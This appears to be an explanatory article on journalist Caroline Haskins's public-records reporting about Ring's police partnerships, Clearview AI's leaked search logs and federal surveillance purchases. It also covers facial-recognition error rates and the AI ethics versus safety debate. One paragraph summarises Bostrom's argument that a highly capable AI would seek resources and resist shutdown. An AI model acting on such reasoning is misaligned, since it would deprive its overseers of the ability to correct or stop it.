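# Caroline Haskins's reporting on surveillance and AI, and its place in AI ethics debates

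## Caroline Haskins's career and the two main strands of concern about AI

Caroline Haskins is an American journalist who reports on technology companies and on what governments do with their products. She has written about home security cameras whose owners share footage with police, facial recognition (software that compares a photographed face with stored images to suggest who the person is), government surveillance contracts, and the AI industry. Her work bears on a long argument over which deserves attention first, the harm that existing AI systems do to people or the catastrophe that a much more capable system might cause.

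### Career

Haskins graduated from New York University and worked at The Outline, a now-closed culture and technology site. She then spent a year as a staff writer at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, where she mainly covered Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, and its agreements with police departments. At BuzzFeed News she broke stories on Ring, the data-analysis company Palantir and Clearview AI, according to Roush (2025), in *Wired hires Haskins as a business reporter*. Clearview sells police a search engine for faces, built by scraping, the automated copying of large amounts of material from websites, usually without permission. Haskins reported the Clearview stories with colleagues, sharing the byline on the largest with Ryan Mac, Brianna Sacks and Logan McDonald. That story included a searchable table of 1,803 publicly funded agencies, according to Reason (2021).

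Business Insider hired Haskins in August 2021 to cover AI and surveillance technology. Talking Biz News reported that she was a research editor and senior tech reporter there when she left to freelance. Roush wrote in March 2025 that she had been freelancing for more than a year, which puts her departure around the start of 2024.

In December 2024 Omidyar Network (2024), a philanthropic organisation that funds work on technology and power, named Haskins one of three reporters in residence. The residency was scheduled to last six months from January 2025 and came with a monthly stipend and travel money. WIRED hired her as a business reporter from March 10, so the job and the planned residency overlapped by several months. In June WNYC's *The Secretive Tech Company Working With the Trump Administration* (2025) said she covered Silicon Valley, surveillance and labour for the magazine. By September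 the podcast Tech Won't Save Us was introducing her as a WIRED staff writer.

### Three habits, and why they are inferences

Haskins writes about police and other arms of the state more than most technology reporters do. She works from documents when she can get them, and she checks companies' claims against evidence the companies do not control. The first two habits are easy to see on her Motherboard author page, *Caroline Haskins*. Ten of the twelve stories in one run there concern Ring, and five of the summaries mention a presentation, an agreement or other documents. The third habit is harder to judge from headlines, though one of the twelve stories draws on a college student's map of Ring's police partnerships, and another on objections from a home security trade association.

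Haskins does not appear to have written anything like a manifesto, so all of this is a reader's inference from what she chose to investigate. Her interviews do not help much, because they are about companies. What Next: TBD's *Ring*, a Slate podcast episode from her BuzzFeed years, covered how a doorbell start-up came to work with more than 600 police departments. Tech Won't Save Us' *Palantir is Thriving Under Trump w/ Caroline Haskins* (2025) covered what Palantir does and its growing influence in government. Her residency profile, Omidyar Network's *Caroline Haskins*, is probably the nearest thing to a statement of aims. It lists government surveillance, harms from consumer-grade technology, and the "network state", the idea that online communities should acquire land and eventually seek recognition as countries. But the profile is written in the third person on a funder's website, and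 it doesn't offer a theory of what is wrong with AI.

Haskins's stories may also reflect the choices of editors and funders. Editors assign beats, and Business Insider hired her for a surveillance beat it had already described. The residency is somewhat better evidence of her own priorities, because Omidyar Network promised its reporters full editorial control and told them to pursue the stories they thought most important. But a funder picks reporters whose interests suit its programme, and Omidyar Network had said this group would focus on technology regulation, market concentration and worker power.

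### How a public-records request works

Much of the documentary evidence in this kind of reporting comes from public-records requests, which are legal demands that a government body release documents. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 established this right at the federal level, and every state has an equivalent law. The requester describes the records clearly enough for an official to find them. The agency searches its files, removes whatever the law lets it withhold, and sends the rest, sometimes for a fee. FOIA gives agencies 20 working days to respond, a deadline they often miss, and lists nine exemptions. Two come up frequently in surveillance reporting, one for trade secrets and confidential business information and the other for certain law enforcement records. A requester who is refused can appeal to the agency and then sue.

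Private companies have no such duty, but a vendor (a company that sells technology to police or other government bodies) has to write to its customers. Once it has emailed a sales script to a police department or signed a contract with a city, a copy is in a public file that anyone may request. A reporter can therefore read a private company's correspondence without a source inside it.

The number of records a request produces varies a great deal. The Markup's *How We Investigated Ring's Crime Alert System for Police Departments* (2023) describes asking the Los Angeles Police Department for every email it had ever received from Ring's Neighbors service. The department sent 202,552 emails, dated from July 2020 to September 2022. One department's files may also be unusual, so reporters often send the same request to many. The Markup's *How to Run a Public Records Audit with a Team of Students*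 (2024) recounts how five journalism students sent requests to 25 police departments that had partnerships with Ring. Refusals or silence from some departments also show how differently agencies interpret similar laws.

Governments publish other documents without a request, such as procurement records, which show what a public body bought, from whom and for how much. These records are quick to search and hard to dispute, but readers can learn almost nothing about how the software was used from an entry that lists only "software licence" and a price.

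Public records law also shapes what a reporter covers. It applies to police departments and immigration agencies but not to an AI laboratory with no government customers, so a journalist who likes working from documents will tend to cover the state whatever her politics. Haskins's attention to policing and her reliance on documents may therefore be partly the same habit, and it would be a mistake to count them as two independent signs of a worldview.

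### The AI ethics strand and the AI safety strand

Public concern about AI falls, very roughly, into two strands. People in the AI ethics strand stress present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. They usually demand AI accountability, meaning that those who build or use an AI system should disclose its use, justify it and answer for its harms. People in the AI safety strand stress loss of control over advanced AI and other catastrophic outcomes. They usually demand technical research into controlling such systems, and limits on building them until that research succeeds.

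*Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had worked at a hedge fund, can be treated as a founding text of the ethics strand. O'Neil argued that scoring systems do the most damage when they are opaque to the people they score, operate at large scale and hurt those who score badly. One of the book's main examples was predictive policing, in which software sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime. Officers there record more minor offences because they are present to see them. The new records go back into the software, which then sends more patrols. Even if every record is accurate, the system keeps sending police to the same poor neighbourhoods.

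Timnit Gebru, founder and executive director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, is a prominent representative of this strand. In The Nation's *AI Hype Enters Its Geopolitics Era* (2025), she discussed how governments had begun to treat AI as a matter of national rivalry.

The corresponding book for the safety strand is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. He concludes that a system much more capable than people, with a goal even slightly different from theirs, would have reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off, even without malice. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is among the best-known people now making a similar case. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop safer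 designs.

People in the two strands compete for attention and money and often disagree about which risks are real, but the definitions do not make the two concerns incompatible. Omidyar Network's residency funded work on both at the same time. One of Haskins's two fellow residents was Garrison Lovely, who covers AI risk and was writing a book on the race to build superintelligence.

Haskins's subjects belong to the ethics strand. Police surveillance became central to that strand because the people it affects did not choose it and cannot opt out, and an error can put them in jail. It was also already widespread. In *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), researchers at Georgetown Law estimated that half of American adults were in a police facial recognition network, mostly because police could search driving licence photos.

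### How facial recognition produces a candidate

A police search begins with a probe image, perhaps a still from a shop's camera. The software locates the face and runs it through a neural network that converts it into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. Training has tuned the network to produce more similar lists for two photos of the same person than for photos of different people. The software compares the probe's list with the list for every face in a gallery, such as a state's mugshots, ranks the gallery by similarity, and gives the officer a set of candidates with scores. Someone is then supposed to examine the candidates, reject the bad ones, and treat any that remain as leads that need other evidence.

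The software can only rank the people in the gallery. If the offender is not among them, the top candidate is an innocent person who looks similar, unless the operator has set a score threshold high enough to return nobody. Larger galleries also produce more false candidates. If the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f* at some threshold, a search of *N* faces returns about *N* × *f* false candidates. When *f* is one in a million, a gallery of a million mugshots gives about one, and a gallery of a billion scraped photos gives about a thousand. This estimate is rough, because errors cluster among people who resemble each other, but it shows why a single accuracy figure is close to meaningless. PBS's *Will Big Tech End Privacy as We Know It*, an interview about Clearview with the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill, opens with a company's claim to identify anyone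 from one photo with about 99 per cent accuracy. Readers would need to know the gallery, the threshold and the quality of the photos to use that number.

### Gender Shades and later testing

*Gender Shades* (2018), the study that made unequal error rates famous, tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female, not this kind of search. For the study, Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, collected photos of 1,270 parliamentarians from three African and three Nordic countries, graded each face on a six-point scale of skin type, and ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each product misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

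Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later. All three companies had improved, with error rates for darker-skinned women falling to under 2 per cent at Microsoft and about 17 per cent at IBM. Amazon's product, which the first study had left out, misclassified 31 per cent of these women. Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex and matching someone's identity are different tasks. That is correct, so *Gender Shades* alone could not show that police facial recognition searches were biased.

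The American Civil Liberties Union had already tried the matching task in 2018, using Amazon's software to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. It got 28 false matches. Nearly 40 per cent of the false matches were people of colour, who held about 20 per cent of the seats. Amazon replied that the test had used the default threshold of 80 per cent and that police should set it much higher. This was a reasonable objection to the test, but it was perhaps also a reason to worry that Amazon shipped the software with that default.

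Much stronger evidence came in December 2019 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. NIST tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photos. In one-to-one comparisons, where the software decides whether two photos show the same person, many algorithms produced false matches for Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as for white faces. In gallery searches, the kind police run, African American women had the highest false match rates, but some of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable difference between groups. The disparity therefore existed in matching too, but it depended heavily on which algorithm a police force had bought.

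Accuracy has improved a lot since *Gender Shades*. In later NIST tests, the best algorithms found the right person well over 99 per cent of the time when they searched good mugshots. The paper's 34.7 per cent figure is an outdated error rate for classifying gender, so it is wrong to cite it as the error rate of police facial recognition.

The tests capture police use of facial recognition less well. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for allegedly stealing watches after a search matched a grainy shop video to his old driving licence photo. A security contractor who had only watched the video then picked him out of a photo line-up, so the identification relied on the same footage as the match. A 2025 Washington Post investigation counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States and found that some departments had arrested people on a match with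 no independent evidence. *Selling Safety* (2026), from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, cites that investigation and an essay on why facial recognition's test scores do not deserve trust. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar criticism of military systems. In the institute's *Why Human Control Isn't Enough in Military AI with Heidy Khlaaf*, she distinguishes accuracy, a narrow measure of a model, from how the model performs in use, where people tend to defer to the machine.

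A recent case comes from immigration enforcement. Two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), have used Mobile Fortify, an app that matches faces and fingerprints, since May 2025. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* cites a finding by the news site 404 Media that the app misidentified one woman twice during a raid. ICE had called the app's results a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status.

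## Public records on Amazon Ring, police and federal contracts

Ring began in 2013 as Doorbot, a start-up selling a doorbell camera whose video owners could watch on their phones. Amazon bought the company in 2018. That year Ring launched Neighbors, a free app on which people post videos and warnings about crime near their homes, and began signing up police departments as partners. The number of agencies with an agreement rose from 61 to 766 during 2019, according to the NBC News investigation *Cute videos, but little evidence* (Farivar, 2020). The agreements required police to keep the terms confidential, so few residents could have known what their police had agreed to.

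### The requests

On December 23, 2018, Haskins sent an early records request on the subject to police in Lakeland, Florida. She filed it through MuckRock, a website that sends records requests and publishes the correspondence, in this case as *Ring, Amazon, Lakeland* (2018). She asked for training materials, contracts, privacy assessments, emails with Amazon, and any study of the technology's accuracy or bias. The department found more than 500 emails, quoted $120 to review them, doubled the estimate, and closed the request when it heard nothing back. Haskins then objected to the price. An official would not waive the fee but offered to search only for emails from Ring, which he guessed would be a handful, and soon sent her a large batch of files.

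By July 2019 Haskins had a template for records requests. It covered instructional materials, agreements and policies, grant paperwork and audits, any document or email mentioning Ring, and any correspondence with Ring's staff. In *Ring, Milwaukee* (2019) she added maps of cameras and the forms residents filled in to get a free one. She later reused the wording for BuzzFeed News in *Ring, National City, CA*, where she also requested an image of the website police used. Sending many cities the same request makes it easier to compare their agreements. If the same clause appears in all of them, it is probably company policy and not something one police chief negotiated.

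Responses to the records requests varied. Milwaukee charged 97 cents and sent records. *Ann Arundel, Ring* (2019) cost Haskins $11 for about 44 pages, but the Maryland county never searched its email, because another office held it and wanted dates and search terms first. *Oklahoma City, Ring* (2019) took from July to the following January. In *Westminster Ring*, a California city asked Haskins for a date range and closed the request after she had not replied for more than a year, so the police are not responsible for every gap in the evidence.

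In *Norman, Ring*, police in Norman, Oklahoma, sent their agreement with Ring and said they had no emails with the company. Haskins pointed out that the agreement required the two sides to communicate before any public statement, and that the department had enclosed public statements. A captain replied that there was nothing further to provide. In *Ring, Pennsylvania* (2019), the Pennsylvania State Police also said they had no relevant documents. That may well have been true, but Norman's reply is a reason not to treat such answers as proof of no contact.

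New Jersey's State Commission of Investigation rejected Haskins's request outright (*Ring, NJ SIC*, 2019). In *FBI, Ring* (2019), she asked the Federal Bureau of Investigation and its 56 field offices for their Ring records, and the bureau replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any. An agency may give this answer, known as a Glomar response, when admitting that records exist would reveal something the law lets it withhold. Because an agency can give it whether or not it has the records, the reply doesn't indicate whether the FBI was working with Ring.

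### What Ring and the police gave each other

In July 2019, Haskins reported on a signed agreement from the Lakeland files in Vice's *Amazon Requires Police to Shill Surveillance Cameras in Secret Agreement*. Police got free use of the Law Enforcement Neighborhood Portal, a website with a map of the Ring cameras in their town. An officer chose a place and time period, and Ring emailed the owners of nearby cameras to ask for their videos. The officer needed no warrant, because the owners could refuse.

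In return, Lakeland's police promised to encourage residents to use the Neighbors app. Ring initially supplied 15 cameras, and each download resulting from the partnership earned the department $10 towards more. A Ring doorbell cost $130 at the time, so 13 downloads paid for one. After the story ran, the department told Motherboard that it had returned all 15 cameras without giving any away.

By December Motherboard had tens of thousands of pages of records from more than 90 cities. Vice's *FUCK CRIME*, Haskins's longest account of them, described similar deals across the country. Cities initially received up to 40 free cameras. Ring staff told police in Green Bay, Wisconsin, how many downloads they had generated and where they ranked among departments. In Chandler, Arizona, an officer asked three of Ring's competitors for a discount or grant. One offered 15 per cent off and the other two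 did not answer. Chandler signed with Ring, which had offered 25 free cameras.

Ring also got control over publicity. Every agreement that Motherboard reviewed required Ring's approval for public statements about it, and in its guidelines Ring told several departments to report any contact from a journalist. Haskins's author page lists another story from the same files, about 46 comments that Ring wrote for police to post on social media. Gizmodo's reporters, who were filing their own records requests, reported in *Amazon's Ring Barred Cops From Using 'Surveillance' to Describe Its Products* that Ring had cut the words "surveillance" and "security cameras" from a New Jersey police chief's statement. Ring said it reviewed messages to make sure they described its products accurately.

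The secrecy clauses did little to stop this reporting, because a city generally cannot use a contract to avoid its duties under public records law. They probably did keep the terms from residents who didn't request the records.

The files include exchanges between police officers about Ring. A commander in Waynesboro, Virginia, asked whether the department would share liability if he posted a video of someone behaving legally at his own home. He thought people might take offence at being called "strange" for knocking on a door and leaving a brochure. An officer in Chatham, New Jersey, called access to 700 cameras a huge investigative resource and expected some of the public to object. An officer in Edgewood, Washington, didn't see the problem. He said police already went door to door asking people with cameras for footage, and the portal merely sped this up.

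### How free the owners were to refuse

The Edgewood officer had a point about the law, because police could already ask anyone for a video. In February 2019, months before Haskins's Lakeland story, The Intercept had drawn on internal emails and a Ring video made for police to describe the portal. The video advertised the same convenience, that officers would no longer have to go door to door. Ring told The Intercept that each request had to include a case number and a limited time range, and that owners could share some, none or all of their videos.

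Critics replied that a police request is hard to refuse. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told Motherboard that refusing would be even harder for someone young, alone or from a minority. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future objected to the speed itself. She argued that the effort of knocking on doors had forced police to save such requests for cases that deserved them. Greer's reply to the officer is stronger because it accepts his description and explains why the change still matters.

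The evidence on whether owners felt pressured to share footage is thin, but it mostly favours Ring. Gizmodo's *Ring Gave Police Stats About Users Who Said 'No'* drew on emails from Fort Lauderdale, Florida, where police made 22 requests over five months in 2018. Ring sent residents 319 emails and the police got 11 videos, a success rate of about 3.5 per cent. People ignored the message rather than clicking the button to refuse, which is much easier to do with an email than with an officer at the door. The emails Gizmodo obtained were also awkward for Ring because they showed the company giving a police department statistics on how often its residents had failed to cooperate. Ring said it no longer did this.

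Haskins had also reported in August 2019 that Ring coached police on how to persuade owners to share footage. Engadget's *Amazon is reportedly teaching police how to get Ring footage* (2019) summarised her findings, which included templates for officers requesting video. TechSpot (2019) repeated a claim that police might get footage from Ring by request if an owner refused. Amazon told TechSpot that it would not release customer information without a valid and binding legal demand.

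On this point the documents seem to support Amazon. Haskins's December story says that when an owner refuses, all police need to do is contact Ring. That sentence was based on a memo from Pomona, California, which told officers to ask Ring to preserve the video. Preserving a video stops it from being deleted while police seek a warrant, but does not give them the video. Amazon's reply was incomplete too. In July 2022 it disclosed that Ring had given police footage without the owner's permission 11 times that year, according to Fortune's *Amazon handed Ring footage to police without user consent* (2022). Ring called these emergencies. It had long reserved the right to share footage in an emergency, but an owner who read only the statement to TechSpot would not have known that.

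### Crime, bias and other things the files could not settle

Public records are very good evidence of deal terms and sales pitches. Ring and the police wrote these documents for each other before any reporter asked about them, so neither could easily disown them later. But the records can't show whether the cameras reduced crime, because neither side had measured that.

Ring's main evidence was a 2015 pilot in Los Angeles, after which it claimed a 55 per cent fall in break-ins. The company would not explain to NBC how it reached the figure. MIT Technology Review found that any effect did not last, since the neighbourhood had more burglaries in 2017 than in any of the previous seven years. Newark police, who ran a similar trial, said they had no records on a control group.

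In telephone interviews with 40 agencies that had worked with Ring for at least three months, Farivar found that 13 had made no arrests from Ring footage, 13 could confirm some, two offered estimates, and 12 did not know. None collected data on whether the partnership reduced crime. A Houston lieutenant said his department already had more solvable evidence than investigators to handle it. These findings seriously undermine Ring's advertising, though they don't show that the cameras fail to deter burglars. Cape Coral, Florida, credited the cameras with part of its fall in crime and said arrested burglars had told officers they looked for Ring cameras. But burglary there had already halved in the decade before the agreement, so this is weak evidence that the cameras deter burglars.

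Bias is even harder to measure from Ring's agreements with police. Motherboard had reported racial profiling on Neighbors, and the agreements gave police a reason to promote the app. But the agreements don't show how often a post about a suspicious stranger reflected the stranger's race, or what an officer did after reading it. A researcher needs the posts themselves to estimate a rate.

The Markup came closer in 2023, using the Los Angeles police emails. Its reporters read a random sample of 1,000 alerts and found that over 30 per cent described no crime, although Ring had told police that it forwarded only posts about crime. They also compared posting rates with income. In Los Angeles, residents of the richest areas posted about seven times as often as those in the poorest. Three other cities showed a similar pattern, 13 showed no significant relationship, and in five, posting rates fell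 as income rose. This is useful evidence of who was using the app, but it does not measure what police did with the alerts.

Only Ring knew how much video police received through its service. In early 2020 it asked the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, to audit its dealings with police. The resulting report, Friedman, Heydari and colleagues' *Ring Neighbors & NPSS*, found that in 2021, up to the time of writing, about 2,000 police agencies had sent more than 20,000 requests and downloaded less than 100 hours of video. A quarter of police requests concerned thefts from vehicles, 16 per cent concerned shootings and 4 per cent concerned vandalism.

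These numbers weaken the claim that police continuously watch a town through its doorbells, but they leave out a lot. Police could view videos on the portal without downloading them, and Ring refused to let the auditors publish how many videos residents had shared. The auditors also had no data on whether police used their own facial recognition software on the footage.

### What changed at Ring

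In July 2019, after months of press coverage of the map, Ring stopped showing police the approximate locations of its customers. CNET had counted more than 50 partner departments in June, and Haskins reported in July that Amazon had told police there were 200. Kelleher (2019) noted in *Amazon's Ring Partners With 400 Police Forces* that Ring published its own figure of 405 on 28 August. The company had not previously made the number public.

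That autumn more than 30 civil rights groups signed an open letter urging local officials to end the partnerships. Ring replied that the letter was based on an "incorrect understanding" of its products, saying police never got access to cameras, account details or addresses without the owner's consent. But the groups mainly objected to police promoting a private surveillance network without public debate, which Ring's safeguards did not address. EFF quoted the president of The Monitoring Association, a trade body for Ring's own industry, who was also troubled by deals to push a particular product without telling consumers.

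Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts began questioning Amazon about Ring in the same period, and his later inquiry brought out the 11 emergency disclosures. Haskins does not deserve sole credit for any of this. The Intercept, CNET, Gizmodo and The Washington Post also reported on the partnerships in 2019, and CNET's Alfred Ng filed records requests too, as in *Ring police partnership* (2019). Her particular contribution was to collect files from 90 cities, which meant Ring could not plausibly describe an embarrassing clause as peculiar to one city.

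The NYU auditors said Ring made more than 100 changes in response to their work. Police requests became public posts on Neighbors. Ring agreed to keep federal and immigration agencies off the service, and it stopped actively recruiting police. Departments kept joining, and by 2023 The Markup counted more than 2,600. That year Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle a Federal Trade Commission case over its failure to keep customers' videos private.

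Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder, stepped down as chief executive in 2023. His successor, Liz Hamren, ended the request tool in January 2024, although police could still get footage with a warrant or in an emergency. Siminoff returned in 2025 and reversed the decision. WBUR's *Ring says police partnerships help solve crimes* describes the replacement, Community Requests, which started that September. It runs through Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Axon reviews each request and stores whatever owners choose to share. Siminoff said requests must have a case number and a time limit, and that police cannot see who ignored them.

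Haskins had reported on a possible deal between Ring and Axon, its eventual partner, in December 2019. Her story included emails about the deal, which Axon declined to discuss at the time.

EFF called the reversal a betrayal of Ring's customers and suggested that the company was profiting from a political mood that favoured surveillance. The timing fits, but EFF's claim about motive is a guess. According to PhoneArena's *Amazon's Ring just made it easier for police to request your footage*, Ring then announced a second partnership, with Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate readers to police. Slashdot's *With Ring, American Consumers Built a Surveillance Dragnet* reports that the partnership drew heavy criticism in February 2026, along with a Ring advertisement and a new feature that recognises familiar faces at the door. Ring and Flock cancelled their integration that month, before it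 launched.

Ring's arrangement with Axon outlasted its deal with Flock. Through Axon, police can again ask Ring owners for video without a warrant, under much tighter rules than those Haskins found in 2019. But the restrictions are still mostly Ring's own policy, which it has changed twice in two years. The NYU auditors argued in 2021 that legislators should regulate how police use private cameras, and Ring's reversal is a good argument for their view.

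### Federal buyers in 2026

In 2026, WIRED, where Haskins was by then a staff writer, used federal procurement records to calculate that ICE and Customs and Border Protection had spent at least $515 million on products from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Palantir.

The total is a minimum because agencies often buy software through resellers, and a search for payments to Microsoft misses contracts in another company's name. It is also a poor measure of surveillance, because an agency may pay the same supplier for email, cloud storage and a system that helps choose whom to deport, and a spending entry may not distinguish them. EPIC, a privacy group, reproduced a passage of the story in a notice titled *WIRED* (2026). The passage says that all but two of the tools in the story predate Donald Trump's second term, but that ICE can now use them with far more data. If that is right, spending is a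 weak guide to what changed, because a tool bought under an old contract can become much more intrusive without costing more.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, made a much smaller purchase. WIRED reported a $1.8 million contract for work on a Palantir tool that helps choose whom to audit. Fawbush's *IRS Seeking Increased Use of Palantir's AI and Data Tools*, a legal website's account of the WIRED story, describes the tool as a pilot called the Selection and Analytic Platform. It combines information from more than 100 separate IRS systems to find the cases likely to recover the most money. Fawbush instead reports an award of up to $11.8 million in January 2025 for this and other Palantir tools, with just under 10 per cent of it going to improve the platform. That share would be less than $1.2 million, so the two accounts may describe different payments. Such confusion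 is common because procurement records list ceilings, commitments and later amendments separately.

Contract records can show much more than what an agency spent. The watchdog group American Oversight obtained records of another Palantir system at the IRS, which the agency's criminal investigators have used since 2018, and shared them with The Intercept. The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump's IRS Conduct "Massive-Scale" Data Mining* put the cost at more than $130 million and listed what investigators can search, including tax returns, bank statements, health insurance data and records of calls and texts. The files do not show how often the software points investigators to the wrong person. Neither Palantir nor the IRS commented.

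## Leaked Clearview AI data and the facial recognition bans

In January 2020 BuzzFeed News searched GovSpend, a database of government spending, and found 12 deals between Clearview AI and police departments. A month later its reporters had an internal Clearview list showing that people at 2,228 organisations had used the company's software. Most were on free trials, which leave no contract or invoice in procurement records for a reporter to request.

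An officer who uploads a photo to Clearview gets back photos of similar faces, with links to the web pages they came from. Its gallery then held more than 3 billion images from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and millions of other sites. Unlike a mugshot file, it could include people with no police record, such as someone who appeared in a wedding photo posted by a cousin.

Kashmir Hill (2020) exposed Clearview AI in the New York Times on January 18, in *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*. In *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition*, the security writer Schneier (2020) quoted a passage about code for pairing the app with augmented-reality glasses, which could let a wearer identify everyone in view. Freddy Martinez of Open The Government, a transparency group, had already obtained police files on Clearview while working with MuckRock. BuzzFeed's reporters had been asking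 about the company since the previous summer, but the Times published first.

Haskins and Ryan Mac worked on all the BuzzFeed stories discussed here. Logan McDonald shared the byline on a February 2020 story about Clearview's accuracy claims, and Brianna Sacks shared it on one about the Los Angeles police. All four names appear on the searchable table that accompanied the main investigation in April 2021.

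### What the leak contained

The February 2020 list gave the number of log-ins and searches for each organisation and the date of its last search. It named about 2,900 institutions, and the reporters left out any that had never run a search. More than 200 of the users were companies, including Walmart and Macy's, although Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had said on television that month that the product was "strictly for law enforcement".

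BuzzFeed News said it had authenticated the logs. Clearview's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, replied that there were "numerous inaccuracies in this illegally obtained information" and declined to comment further. Clearview had confirmed to Fortune (2020) that hackers had stolen its client list. These statements probably strengthened the case that the data was real, because they implied that it had been taken from Clearview.

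The April 2021 investigation drew on leaked data about searches from 2018 to February 2020 and tens of thousands of pages from more than 140 public-records requests. The reporters also put questions to all 1,803 American public bodies in the data, whose staff had run almost 340,000 searches.

These searches were very unevenly distributed. New York City police ran more than 11,000, and ten of the heaviest users that BuzzFeed News named accounted for about a fifth of the total, while many other organizations ran only a handful. Some searches were tests, like those of a North Carolina police chief who tried his own photos and got no matches. The 340,000 figure is therefore a poor measure of how many investigations used the software, though it is a good measure of how widely the software had spread.

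The public records showed how Clearview's app spread among police. The company emailed individual officers, told them to "run wild" and encouraged them to try the app on friends and family. It also emailed police in Lakeland, Florida, the city whose files had started Haskins's Ring reporting, and promised a trial with no strings attached. Until March 2020, officers could sign up without a supervisor's approval.

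### Asking the agencies

Of the 1,803 bodies, 337 (19 per cent) confirmed that employees had used or tested Clearview, 210 (12 per cent) denied it and 1,159 (64 per cent) did not answer. The remaining 97 declined to comment, according to TechNadu's *Your Local Police Department May Have Used Clearview AI to Surveil You* (2021). FlowingData (2021) copied the text on the day of publication, when it listed 335 confirmations and 1,161 bodies that had not answered, so BuzzFeed seems to have updated its story as late replies came in.

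Some of the 210 denials may be wrong, so they can't all be counted as errors in the data. Another 69 organizations denied using Clearview at first, then looked again and found that their employees had used it. If BuzzFeed counted all 69 among its confirmations, 279 organizations initially said no and about a quarter of them were wrong. That share is a minimum, because others may never have looked properly. In Chula Vista, California, a police captain insisted that officers could not sign up for such a service on their own. He later found that a few had, and told the reporters that the department would never have known without their inquiry.

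Some of the 210 agencies that denied using Clearview were surely right. BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool* acknowledged in notes to its table that some names were misspelled and some agencies were listed in the wrong state, and warned that a listing did not prove use. A clerical error is a less likely explanation for the Bergen County sheriff's office in New Jersey, which denied any use although the data listed more than 7,800 searches.

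The federal government had the same trouble finding out. In June 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, published a survey of 42 agencies. The GAO also interviewed officials and reviewed some documents, according to Defense One's *20 Federal Agencies Used Face-Recognition Tech in 2019-20* (2021). Ten agencies told the GAO that they had used Clearview. Haskins and Mac reported in BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use* that five others said they had not, although the leaked data listed searches by their staff. One of the five was the criminal investigation arm of the IRS, whose spokesman had acknowledged in April a small amount of trial use.

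The GAO said that agencies had reported their own use and had several chances to correct their answers. Any wrong answers probably came from ignorance rather than lying. Of the 14 agencies that used outside facial recognition systems, 13 had no way to track which ones their employees used. Techdirt's *GAO's Second Report On Facial Recognition Tech Provides More Details* describes an answer to the GAO that changed from no use to more than 1,000 searches after someone checked. A vendor's automatic log is better evidence than a manager's answer for whether anyone at an agency had used the software.

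The log is much weaker evidence on anything else, because it doesn't show why an officer ran a search or whether an arrest followed. It also stops in February 2020, so it misses departments that started later. Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*, published in September 2026, reported that police at Nashville's airport started using Clearview in May 2020.

### "100% accurate"

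Clearview told police departments that an independent panel had found it "100% accurate" across all demographic groups. In its report, which Ekeland later sent to Senator Edward Markey, the panel said it had used the same basic method that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used in its 2018 test of Amazon's software. Haskins, Mac and McDonald obtained the report through a records request and asked the ACLU about it for *The ACLU slammed a facial recognition company* (2020).

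The two tests measured different things. The ACLU had searched for members of Congress among other people's arrest photos, where every match was a mistake. Clearview's panel searched for 834 federal and state lawmakers in Clearview's own gallery, which contained pictures of them, and checked whether the top two results showed the right person. The panel's test provided almost no evidence of what the software returns when the person isn't in the gallery. Jacob Snow, an ACLU lawyer, raised that question with Haskins and Mac.

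Ton-That replied that Clearview had searched a gallery more than 100,000 times larger than the ACLU's. That was a fair point, since finding the right face among 2.8 billion is difficult, but politicians have many clear photos online, while a robbery suspect on a grainy video may have none. The panelists were a retired judge, an AI entrepreneur and an urban analyst, none of whom appeared to have expertise in facial recognition. Clearview removed the ACLU's name from its website after the organization complained.

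BuzzFeed also had someone with access to the app run more than 30 searches, some of them for computer-generated faces. Any match for these faces is false because the people don't exist. Clearview matched two of them, a woman of colour and a girl of colour, to real people, but it made no false matches for the white faces. The test was sensibly designed, but two errors are far too few to establish a racial difference.

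Clearview was wrong to advertise its algorithm as perfect, but the algorithm did well in later federal tests. In *Clearview AI finally takes part in a federal accuracy test*, Hill reported in 2021 that it was good at deciding whether two photos showed the same person. That November, it also ranked among the top ten of nearly 100 vendors in a federal test of searches through millions of photos.

In defence of Clearview, Ton-That had also pointed out in 2021 that nobody had reported a wrongful arrest involving the company. But in November 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. Hill and Mac, who had by then joined the Times, reported that the sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, had relied on a Clearview match, which the warrant application called a "credible source". BuzzFeed's data included nearly 4,200 searches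 by Jefferson Parish, which had not answered BuzzFeed's questions. The reporters had also obtained emails from 2019 in which one officer asked another whether reports should name Clearview or stay vague, and the other suggested the phrase "investigative techniques".

### The New York suspect and the child exploitation cases

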